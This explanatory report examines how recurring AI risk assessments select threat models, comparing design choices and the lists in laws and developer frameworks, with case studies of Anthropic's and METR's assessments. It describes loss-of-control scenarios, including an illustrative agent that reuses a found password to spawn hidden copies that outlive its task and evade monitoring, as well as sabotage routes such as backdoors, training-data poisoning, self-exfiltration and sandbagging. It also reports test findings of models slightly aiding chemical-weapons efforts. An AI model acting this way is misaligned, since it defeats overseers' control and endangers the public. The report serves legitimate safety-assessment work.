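# Choosing threat models for recurring AI risk assessments: one worst case, rotation or broad coverage

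## What recurring AI risk assessments are and how they can choose threat models

A risk assessment of a frontier AI developer is a structured attempt to judge whether the developer's most capable AI systems could cause catastrophic harm and whether its safeguards would prevent it. The developer's own staff usually carry out the assessment. Outside evaluators sometimes review it, and a few now run their own. The assessors write a report describing how serious harm could happen, what the systems can do, which safeguards are in place and how much risk they think remains. The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, follows this pattern, with separate parts for different threats.

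Developers base decisions on these conclusions, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two examples from 2025. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 found no definitive evidence of dangerous chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear abilities, but the company put the model under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that further testing would show them. Google DeepMind added precautions to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model set off an early warning for chemical and biological risk.

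Each of those was a judgement about one model before release. Developers and evaluators now also run recurring risk assessments, which cover the same organisation or class of systems each time, either on a schedule or when a set trigger occurs, such as a serious incident. A cycle is one round of assessment, from setting the scope to publishing the findings. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's policy is to issue a Risk Report every three to six months.

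The most obvious reason to repeat an AI risk assessment is that AI systems change quickly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises an investigation by METR, a US research nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI. It reports that Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July 2026, another in August to September and another in September to October. An assessor who stopped collecting evidence in June would have examined none of them. Staleness is the loss of a finding's value as systems and safeguards change. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that new products and new software for running models autonomously also change a system, even when the underlying model stays the same. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is hard to bound the risk of losing control of AI with confidence even a few months ahead.

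The other reason is that much of the use happens inside the company. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies run their newest models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, available to its staff for at least six weeks before announcing it. An assessment timed to the public release comes too late for anything that goes wrong in those weeks, and a model that the company never releases gets no assessment.

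### One model or the whole company

A model-based assessment examines a single model, normally just before release. Evaluators typically send it tasks through an external interface to see what it can do. A company-based assessment examines the developer, including all its models (even unreleased ones), the permissions it gives them, its monitoring and how its staff respond to warnings. It takes place on a schedule or after an incident, rather than when a model is launched.

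In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR committed to company-based assessments, planning to assess each company "as an entity" periodically and combine the results into a picture of the industry. METR tried this in early 2026 and, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), judged it much more promising for risks from misaligned AI than assessing single models at release. That judgment calls for some caution because METR was reporting on its own project to its supporters, but the reasoning for company-based assessments does not depend on it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that many risks depend on a developer's live systems and internal practices, which an evaluator testing a model from outside cannot see.

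Release-time testing is still useful when release creates the danger. For example, an outsider who wants help with a pathogen usually has to wait until the model is on sale.

The distinction matters for choosing threat models because a company is a much larger subject than a model, and its assessors do not have enough people to examine everything. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has struggled to hire enough researchers.

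### The terms, worked through one example

A threat model describes who or what could cause a given serious harm, by what route, and what they would need to succeed. For example, an AI company's own agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) could start a "rogue deployment", METR's term for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. They would use the computers and passwords they already use for work. To succeed, they would need the skill to set up such an operation, some tendency to do it, and a way past the company's monitoring.

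The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey of practice, describes two ways to build a threat model. Analysts can start from a catastrophe and work back to how AI might enable it, or start from what models can do and project forward to misuse or accident. The Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, Meta and OpenAI, recommends combining the two.

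A scenario is one concrete sequence of events within a threat model, specific enough to test or estimate, unlike a general claim such as "AI might escape". For example, an engineer leaves an agent running experiments overnight. The agent finds a password in a configuration file, uses it to start copies of itself on idle machines, and labels the job as a routine test. The engineer closes the original task in the morning, but the copies keep running. An evaluator can build a replica of that computing cluster, plant the password, and count how often the agent takes it and how often the monitor raises an alarm.

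Rogue deployment is one form of a wider threat model, loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people cannot readily stop them. Four others come up regularly:

- Chemical and biological weapons: AI gives people with few resources the expertise to build weapons that previously took a well-funded state.
- Cyberattack: AI finds weaknesses in software and helps an attacker exploit them, for example against power or water systems.
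- Automated AI research: AI systems take over the work of improving AI, and capabilities grow faster than anyone can check or govern them.
- Manipulation: AI shifts what large numbers of people believe or do, on behalf of whoever operates it.

The Forum found consensus emerging around all of these except manipulation, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) counts among the catastrophic risks.

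Coverage is the share of the relevant threat models that an assessment examines. An assessor who studies only loss of control, one of the five threat models, has coverage of one fifth. This fraction is less exact than it looks because it depends on which threat models someone chose to list. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, found no objective criterion for when a set of scenarios is sufficient, even in cybersecurity, where analysts have worked on shared catalogues of attacks for years.

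Depth is how much evidence and analysis an assessment devotes to each threat model. A shallow assessment of rogue deployment might consist of one public benchmark and the company's own description of its monitoring. In a deep one, evaluators would spend weeks inside the company, reading agents' logs and trying to fool the monitors. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* splits the subject into three investigations: what a developer's internal incidents reveal about its agents' alignment, whether those agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up the developer's own research.

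Making a risk model more complicated does not necessarily make the assessment deeper. Three more weeks of reading logs add depth to the work on rogue deployment, but twenty more boxes in the diagram may not. Where evidence is sparse, extra steps and branches can give a false sense of accuracy. Jackson and colleagues note that a risk model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, while one with ten parameters has forty-five. Most current risk models assume that the parameters are independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection.

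An assessment is credible to the extent that an informed outsider has reason to rely on its conclusion. Deep work doesn't guarantee this. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's evaluators had extensive access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and say that the redactions mattered, but readers still have to take much on trust. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had no redactions, but its weakness is that it was based solely on the company's own report. In an assessment of rogue deployment, an outsider would want to know whether the evaluators attacked the monitors or only read about them.

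### Four designs

Assessors who repeat an AI risk assessment every few months have to decide each time which threat models to analyse. A fixed design covers the same threat model in every cycle, while a rotating design covers different ones in turn. A broad design covers many in every cycle. A core-plus-rotation design keeps one or a few threat models in every cycle and adds others in turn.

Suppose five analysts work on a three-month cycle, which gives them fifteen analyst-months, and they recognise the five threat models above. In the core-plus-rotation design, three analysts work on the core and two work on the next threat model in the rotation.

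| Design | Coverage in one cycle | Analyst-months per threat model examined | Time until the next look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 of 5 | 15 | 3 months; never for the other four |
| Rotating | 1 of 5 | 15 | 15 months |
| Broad | 5 of 5 | 3 | 3 months |
| Core-plus-rotation | 2 of 5 | 9 on the core, 6 on the other | 3 months for the core, 12 for the rest |

In practice, work on different threat models overlaps. Tests of hacking skill are relevant to both cyberattack and rogue deployment, and access to a company's logs may help with several investigations at once. So three analyst-months spent on one threat model in a broad assessment probably produce more than a fifth of what fifteen would.

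The usual choice for a fixed design is the worst-case threat model, the one whose outcome the assessors judge most severe among those they find plausible. Its defenders would argue that analysts can build on what they learned in earlier assessments. Analysts who attacked a company's monitors in the spring know where to look in the autumn, and they can rerun the same tests and report whether the results have changed. If one outcome is far worse than the rest, there is also a strong case for giving it priority, and perhaps all of the analysts' time. The main drawback is that a fixed assessment leaves out other threats. A developer could have excellent defences against rogue deployment but poor ones against a customer who wants help making a dangerous pathogen, and an assessment that covered only rogue deployment would not reveal that weakness.

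The phrase "worst case" can also mislead, because it sounds like an upper limit on risk. Jackson and colleagues observe that methods covering only some scenarios tend to give lower bounds on the total risk, whereas assurance that something is safe requires an upper bound. Even a thorough study of the most severe threat model bounds only the risk from that threat model.

A search of the AI literature found nobody arguing for a rotating design, so the case for it has to rest on reasoning. The argument would be roughly that each threat model gets the full team when its turn comes, everything on the list is eventually examined, and the company cannot concentrate its preparation on one topic if the assessors keep the order secret. The drawback is that findings go out of date, because fifteen months between examinations is a very long time for a developer that finished three models between July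 and October. The team would also have to relearn each subject when it came up again, perhaps with different people, and a threat that grew quickly just after its turn could go unexamined for over a year.

The argument for broad coverage is that nobody knows which threat will materialise first, so it makes sense to keep some watch on all of them. One team looking across the list may also notice that a new hacking ability makes rogue deployment easier. But five shallow analyses might not support a conclusion about any of the threats. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) illustrates this problem. The lab assessed models across several risks. For biological and chemical risks, it could not rule out that most of the models fell in its "yellow zone", an intermediate warning band, and it wrote that any further claim would require detailed threat modelling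 and in-depth assessment. That result is honest but gives a decision-maker little new information. Still, if the evidence on a threat is as sparse as Jackson and colleagues say it often is, analysts may run out of useful work on it well before month fifteen, in which case they would lose little depth by covering more threats.

Core-plus-rotation is the natural compromise. Its defenders would say it keeps an unbroken series on the most important threat and ensures that the others eventually get serious attention. Charnock and colleagues propose a similar minimum without a rotation. They say assessments should at least cover the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on them and the alignment of the models, and then extend to other areas. The worry is that the compromise still has each problem in a weaker form. The core threat gets nine analyst-months instead of fifteen, the others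 still wait a year, and a team that has built its tools and contacts around one core threat will be slow to admit that another has become more important.

### What would separate the designs

A non-exhaustive literature search found no study that directly compares these designs for AI assessments. Any argument for one design over another therefore has to rely on evidence gathered for other purposes, and the value of that evidence depends on the answers to four questions.

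Analyst-months are only a proxy for how deep an analysis goes. Extra effort matters if it changes the conclusion, for instance by finding a way past the monitors that a quicker analysis would have missed. Whether it does may depend on the threat model. Cybersecurity analysts can start from MITRE ATT&CK, a shared catalogue of attackers' techniques, while Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for manipulation, loss of control, or chemical and biological weapons. A few analyst-months may therefore achieve more on cyberattack than on rogue deployment.

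An assessment can miss threat models that are on its list but that nobody examined this cycle, and a reader can see that gap. Threat models that never reached the list are harder to notice, and a broad design can miss them as completely as a fixed one.

Readers may want to compare results across cycles. For example, if METR reported in one cycle that agents could start a rogue deployment but not hide a large one, readers would want to know in the next whether that still held. Keeping the same threat model should make this easier, but it does not guarantee comparable results. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, so assessors may have to replace their tests between cycles even when the threat model stays the same.

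Companies can prepare for assessments they expect, which is sometimes useful. A company that strengthens its monitors because evaluators will attack them ends up with better monitors. But preparation becomes a problem when the company improves only what the evaluators inspect, or when training teaches a model to do well on known tests. Cotra writes that it is already hard to tell whether good scores on alignment benchmarks reflect anything more than such training. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced assessments among the options for timing, which would keep a company from knowing when evaluators will come. With a fixed design, however, the company would still know what they will examine.

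## What laws and company frameworks tell assessors to cover

Assessors are not entirely free to choose their threat models. By late 2026, a European code of practice, a California law and the developers' own safety frameworks (published policies on how a company will assess and limit catastrophic risk) each name between two and five threats, all of which an assessment has to cover. They therefore require broad coverage of a short list, rather than a single worst case or a rotation. These documents show what regulators and companies want covered, but not whether assessments made this way find more than a deep study of one threat would.

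The lists overlap heavily. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) sets out the threat models in twelve companies' policies as of December 2025. By a count of its table, eleven cover chemical or biological weapons, eleven cover cyberattack in some form, and six cover automated AI research. Four name loss of control or a closely related threat, such as misalignment or a model copying itself across servers (five if Microsoft's "advanced autonomy" counts), and two name manipulation. Rogue deployment, the threat METR's evaluators have worked on most, therefore had no clear place in most of these policies.

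### The European code

The EU's AI Act puts legal obligations on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm across society. A company can demonstrate that it complies by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (Stelling, Murray et al., *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). Signing is voluntary, but the Act's obligations apply whether or not a company signs.

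The Code's Safety and Security chapter, published in July 2025, requires every signatory to assess four risks, even if they are hard to test: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

Signatories must also identify other risks the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, drawing on research, incidents and experience with similar models. They then decide which of those risks are systemic. This is the only part of the rules discussed here that directly addresses threat models nobody has listed yet, although a company could complete the process and report that it found nothing new.

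For each risk on the resulting list, the Code requires the company to develop an "appropriate" number of scenarios at an appropriate level of detail, so the company largely decides how deep to go. One developer might write a single detailed scenario about an agent copying itself onto idle machines, and another might write ten scenarios of a short paragraph each. Both could claim to comply, and the EU's AI Office would have to judge whether each had done enough.

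The company must then define risk tiers for each threat. The Code's provision, as quoted by METR, requires the tiers to be measurable and to include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The Code therefore lists a risk before requiring a measurement, whereas OpenAI requires the measurement first.

A company must complete a full assessment before it puts a model on the EU market. During development, it runs lighter evaluations at trigger points it sets itself, such as after a certain amount of time or computing power, or when more people get access. It must update its report to the AI Office when it has reason to think its case for accepting the risk no longer holds, for instance because of a serious incident or a material change in what the model can do. For its most capable models, the update is due at least every six months, with some exceptions.

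### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as one where a model could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, by evading the control of its developer or user, or by acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

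Manipulation is not among those routes, and the single-incident rule would probably exclude most of it anyway. A model could do great damage by slowly shifting what millions of voters believe, without causing any one incident of that size.

The law requires large developers to publish a framework and review it at least once a year. Under the provision on thresholds, which METR quotes, they must describe how they define and assess capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but they choose the thresholds themselves. They must also send the state's emergency-services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule they propose. This reporting requirement is relevant to the concern about models that staff use for weeks before release, but it covers "any assessment" without specifying how thorough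 the assessment should be.

The penalties may also discourage long lists of threats. Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million per violation of a developer's own framework, and say it remains unclear what would count as a violation. A company that promises to assess more threats has more promises it could break, though there is no evidence that any company has shortened its list for this reason.

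New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set the harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the law close to California's SB 53, and both laws require developers to publish a framework.

### How OpenAI decides what to track

OpenAI has published the criteria it uses to pick threats. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five, and a capability has to meet all of them to become a "Tracked Category". In plain terms:

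- Plausible: someone can trace a route from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI could build them, that closely follow the capability behind the harm.
- Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: people could not already do the same thing at that scale or cost without frontier AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can undo it.

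Three areas met OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it could open new routes to severe harm, and the safeguards must then be in place during development as well.

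OpenAI made five more areas "Research Categories", which could pose severe risks but do not yet meet the criteria. They are long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), autonomous replication and adaptation, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI said it was developing threat models and tests for them. The announcement set no deadline for promoting or dropping a research category.

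OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas, but noted that other labs did some of the things he criticised.

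In May 2026 OpenAI issued a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the Californian and European rules. It covers cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Its severity threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, and the financial figure is more than a hundred times lower than in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) said when announcing the new document that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. An assessor at OpenAI therefore works from two lists with different entries and different severity thresholds.

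The older list may soon change. In August 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described this as a rewrite. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by early November. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied the April 2025 framework to judge the company's Astra model Critical for cybersecurity. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported the same label on November 5, and the posts from October 7 to November 9 on OpenAI's *Safety* news page include no new framework.

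The August post was mostly about monitoring, alignment and securing the places where OpenAI trains its models, and it did not announce new threat categories. If the rewrite follows the post, it may change how OpenAI protects itself during training more than what it assesses.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a different short list. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, compare the February 2026 version with the one before it. Anthropic added "high-stakes sabotage", the risk that a model with wide access to sensitive systems manipulates how its successors are trained or used. It split chemical and biological weapons into novel and non-novel, and kept automated AI research. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as references to cyber operations, which had only ever been under "active assessment". The policy does not explain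 the removals. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may now consider these risks unlikely to reach catastrophic scale.

About six months later, OpenAI decided that cyber capability had reached the company's highest level of concern, and restricted a model because of it. Anthropic had taken cyber off its list, though both companies had much the same public evidence about what AI could do. Anthropic still has to address cyber under its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers its legal duties. But the disagreement suggests that a company's short list reflects its own judgement at least as much as any settled ranking of threats.

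Anthropic's regular Risk Reports have to cover all its public models. They cover internal models only when Anthropic determines they could pose significant extra risk, so the company decides part of the scope in each cycle.

Anthropic's first policy called for new evaluations every three months. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) records that one round finished three days late, that the delay let staff improve their methods, and that the company then extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation" (elicitation is getting a model to show the full extent of its abilities). This is one company's account of missing its own deadline, so it has an interest in the explanation, but it is still a real case of assessors giving up frequency for depth.

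Studying one threat model in depth can still leave the level of risk unclear. In explaining the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) says its models pass most of the quick tests for biological risk, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't establish that the risk is high either. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out more. The results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Spending fifteen analyst-months on one threat model would not necessarily have solved this, because part of the delay comes from the laboratory work itself.

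Anthropic has also redefined its thresholds several times. According to the log, it split its threshold for automated AI research into two levels in March 2025. Williams and Freund report that version 3.0 replaced both with a single threshold, which is AI that compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Version 3.3, effective May 26, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Each change may have been an improvement, but it is harder to tell whether the risk from automated research rose between 2025 and 2026 when Anthropic assessed it against slightly different thresholds.

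Google DeepMind's list is longer than those of its two rivals. METR records five threat models in version 3.0 of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework: CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, automated machine-learning research and misalignment. DeepMind builds the framework around "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a given route if nobody took precautions. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it had sharpened these levels to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. In April 2026 it added another kind of level, "Tracked Capability Levels", in certain domains.

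The table puts the rules and the three companies' frameworks side by side.

| Document | Threats named | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, plus any others the company identifies | Full assessment before a model goes on the market; updates at least every six months for the most capable models, sooner if the case for accepting the risk fails |
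| California SB 53 | CBRN weapons, cyberattack and other serious crimes without human oversight, evading control | Framework reviewed yearly; summaries on internal use every three months by default |
| New York RAISE Act | Close to California's | Published framework; in effect from January 2027 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Findings published with each frontier release |
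| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Before deployment; possibly also during development and after release |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3 | Novel and non-novel chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes sabotage, automated AI research | Risk Report every three to six months, with updates on individual models in between |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, automated research, misalignment | Early-warning tests, followed by a wider assessment |

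OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's policy each cover three of the five threat models from the previous section, but not the same three. DeepMind's framework covers all five. The EU Code covers four and treats automated AI research mainly as a possible cause of loss of control.

The table doesn't show how much work goes into each entry. OpenAI comes closest to describing how it divides that work. It runs automated tests often enough to keep up with new models, and adds expert-led "deep dives" to check that those tests measure the right things. This sensible approach resembles broad coverage with occasional depth, but OpenAI does not say which categories get deep dives or how often.

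### SaferAI's scores

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has made the most detailed attempt to grade these frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria and supported each score with a quotation and a reason. The criteria come from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Of their four headings, the most relevant here is risk identification, which covers whether a company classifies known risks, looks for unknown ones and models how each could lead to harm.

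Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for risk identification was 16%. A company that matched the best score achieved on each criterion would have reached a "peer ceiling" of 54% overall and 47% for risk identification.

Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Their frameworks focus on set categories, such as CBRN and cyber offence, and don't define a process for identifying new threats. A company can therefore assess every item on its list in every cycle without checking whether the list covers the right threats.

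A score of 16% does not mean that these companies do 16% of what is needed. SaferAI graded them against a standard taken from its own earlier paper, and a nuclear regulator's idea of good practice may not suit a field this young. SaferAI acknowledges that scoring is subjective, that it looked for commitments without judging their quality, and that companies may do more or less than they write down. The study also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. The finding about unknown risks seems more reliable, because it depends on whether a commitment exists at all.

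### Orphan risks and the case for a short list

*Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, a Future of Being Human preprint by the risk researcher Andrew Maynard, examines what happens to the threats left off these lists. Maynard compared the safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He argues that four filters determine which risks remain in a framework a company writes for itself: whether the company can measure the risk, how severe the harm is, whether anyone can audit the result, and how much of a competitive disadvantage acting on the risk would create. He calls the risks that these filters exclude "orphans".

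Maynard's main example is persuasion at OpenAI. The company's first framework, in December 2023, graded persuasion from low to critical alongside cyber, CBRN and model autonomy. OpenAI had dropped it sixteen months later, but in May 2026 it returned as "harmful manipulation" in the document OpenAI wrote for regulators. Maynard sees little evidence that the risk had suddenly grown in between. He thinks the list changed because someone else was choosing it. He calls the gap between a company's list and the regulators' list the "safety differential".

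The sequence of events supports Maynard, but it is one case, and timing alone cannot rule out that OpenAI also changed its mind. Maynard rewrote the preprint from a draft he had produced with Anthropic's Fable 5 model, so readers who want to rely on the details of the comparison should check them against the companies' documents.

OpenAI kept working on persuasion after removing it from its framework, but Maynard notes that the work no longer had published thresholds, responses fixed in advance or a public record of successive versions. Outsiders could no longer tell whether OpenAI was doing more or less about the risk. The removal therefore damaged the work's credibility, whatever its effect on depth.

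Developers still have a good case for keeping their lists short. A threshold matters only if crossing it forces the company to act, and a company can prepare properly for only a limited number of thresholds. Anthropic says that its requirements on chemical and biological weapons led it to build better classifiers (automated filters that block dangerous requests and answers), and that it activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025. This is Anthropic's own account, but the safeguards exist. A framework with thirty categories seems unlikely to have produced thirty sets of safeguards in the same time.

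OpenAI also argues that monitoring after release may address influence operations better than testing a model beforehand, because so much depends on who is using the model and on what scale. This is a persuasive reason to leave manipulation out of a pre-release test, but a much weaker reason to leave it out of a recurring assessment of the whole company, since that assessment would examine the monitoring itself. Assessors could ask how many influence operations the company caught last quarter, how long each had been running, and who found it.

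The cost of acting on a risk also complicates the developers' case. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic admitted its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Likewise, if listing a threat can lead to an expensive obligation, a company has a reason to find that the threat does not meet its criteria. This does not show that OpenAI or Anthropic did so, but a company that must pay for the obligations is a poor sole judge of which threats belong on the list.

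### Does "measurable" exclude the risks least understood?

Four of OpenAI's five research categories concern ways a model might escape human control, and these are among the threats for which analysts have the fewest tested methods. Sandbagging is especially hard to measure, because a model that does badly on purpose interferes with the test that would reveal it. A strict rule of measuring a threat before adding it to the main list could keep sandbagging off that list for as long as models were good at it.

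A risk can also fail the test even if it is well understood. Governments understand nuclear weapons well, but OpenAI explains that it cannot fully study their development outside a classified setting. It also points to physical barriers, such as access to fissile material. The criterion therefore excludes a threat that other people can assess, which suggests giving the work to them.

OpenAI had published a scale for grading persuasion in 2023, so it did not drop the category for lack of a way to grade it. According to Maynard, the company explained that risks of this kind did not fit a framework for preventing specified severe harms. Because persuasion works gradually, the requirement that harm be sudden or irreversible would be another obstacle to including it. Critics who object only to the word "measurable" would therefore not address the exclusion of slow, diffuse harms.

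Companies also apply the word "measurable" unevenly. Biological risk is on nearly every list and has accepted tests, yet Anthropic reports that even extensive testing could not settle whether its models were dangerous. DeepMind added misalignment and manipulation to its framework without waiting for settled methods. The criterion leaves companies a lot of discretion over how good a test has to be.

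The EU lists the risk first and then requires a measurable tier for it, which avoids the exclusion but does not create the missing science. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and gives no tiers for it in the published framework. It does describe three tiers for loss of control. The middle one includes a model that can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring, for example by planting software flaws that survive expert review. OpenAI labels most of this exploratory too, but thirteen months earlier it had announced only that it was working on such threat models. The legal duty may have prompted the progress, or the research may have been coming anyway, but evaluators now have something specific to test and criticise.

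Listing a risk that has no good test is still useful to an assessor, provided that the company admits the gap and does not present a weak test as reassurance. The next cycle's team can then see where to work on better methods instead of running the same benchmark again. Companies could also publish the threat models they considered but left off the list, with the reason for each. That would take far less work than assessing them all, and an outsider could see whether cyber was left out because the analysis found it minor or because nobody had time to look.

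## AI assessments that have been repeated or reviewed from outside

A framework's list of threats doesn't determine how much work assessors do on each one, or whether they study the same ones next time. Anthropic has published a series of assessments since 2025, and METR has reviewed much of the series from outside. METR has also studied a single threat at four companies, and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, has tested a list of risks twice. Nobody designed this work to compare ways of choosing threat models, so the cases differ in several respects at once.

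### Anthropic's reports, from one threat model to four

Anthropic started with one threat model, sabotage by models that have access to an organisation's systems. In late October 2025 it published a pilot report on this risk for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible, and called the exercise practice for obligations that its Responsible Scaling Policy might later impose. It seems to have picked sabotage partly because it expected its policy to require such a report.

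An internal Stress-Testing Team and METR both reviewed the pilot. Anthropic (2025) showed them the passages it had removed from the public version and asked whether the removals were appropriate. Most of the evidence dated from before August 20, when Anthropic finished the main draft, so it was about ten weeks old at publication. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also argued that its conclusion would hold for future models within a defined scope. Such an argument can keep a finding useful after newer models arrive, provided someone checks that those models fall within the scope.

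A second sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, followed on February 11, 2026. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported its conclusion as "low, but not negligible". The sabotage report covered harm that models cause largely on their own initiative. But Anthropic's tests also showed Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly helping, in small ways, with efforts toward chemical weapons in certain settings where the model operates a computer. A narrow assessment can thus turn up evidence about a threat outside its scope. Someone still has to follow up on that evidence, and a sabotage report has no obvious place for this work.

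In its first full Risk Report, dated February 2026, Anthropic assessed four threat models: sabotage, automated research and development, "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons (roughly, the known kinds, within reach of individuals or small groups), and novel ones that a better-resourced team might build. It took all four directly from its policy. Anthropic wrote that it was focusing on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks" and that the report was not a comprehensive answer to regulators.

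When Anthropic included sabotage, it prioritised versions of the threat that could raise the chance of a global catastrophe by half or more. If, for illustration, the chance of such a catastrophe were 2% without sabotage and 3% with it, the expected harm from the extra percentage point would be about half the expected harm at the original 2%. By this reasoning, sabotage belongs on the list because it makes the most severe threats more likely, even though it isn't the most severe threat itself. Anthropic also included it because working on sabotage now would give the company early experience with problems it expects to meet again.

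Going by the contents list, the February report gave sabotage 45 pages, non-novel weapons 17, novel weapons seven and automated research five. Page counts are a crude measure of depth, but the nine-to-one ratio between sabotage and automated research is too large to ignore. In the sabotage section, Anthropic examined eight routes to harm, including a model deliberately doing poor safety research, planting backdoors in code, poisoning its successors' training data, copying itself out of the company, and running a lasting rogue deployment inside it. So although the report covered four threat models, in practice it was closer to a fixed design, with most of the analysis going to the threat Anthropic had already studied twice.

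Anthropic's August report kept all four threat models and runs to 186 pages. The first threat model was renamed "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and expanded to more than 65 pages. Anthropic also rebuilt the argument around eight claims. One is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, which gives critics a specific claim to dispute. Another covers misalignment that someone engineers on purpose, which had no heading of its own in February. The report includes a two-page review of the assessment by Claude, though a model's opinion of a report on its own trustworthiness is weak evidence.

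| Threat model | Pilot, 2025 | Opus 4.6 sabotage report, February 11 | Risk Report, February 2026 | Risk Report, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, later "misalignment in high-stakes settings" | Very low, not fully negligible | Low, not negligible (in Axios' words) | Very low, not negligible | Low |
| Automated research and development | Not assessed | Not assessed | Very low | Low |
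| Non-novel chemical and biological weapons | Not assessed | Not assessed | Very low, not negligible | Raised, to low at most |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Not assessed | Not assessed | Low, with substantial uncertainty | No change reported |

The August ratings come partly from secondhand accounts, which disagree on one entry. A security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports two increases and an unchanged "low" rating for automated research, though with "noticeably less conviction" because models had maxed out Anthropic's best task-based tests. But Anthropic's own February table lists that risk as "very low", so three of the four ratings seem to have gone up in six months.

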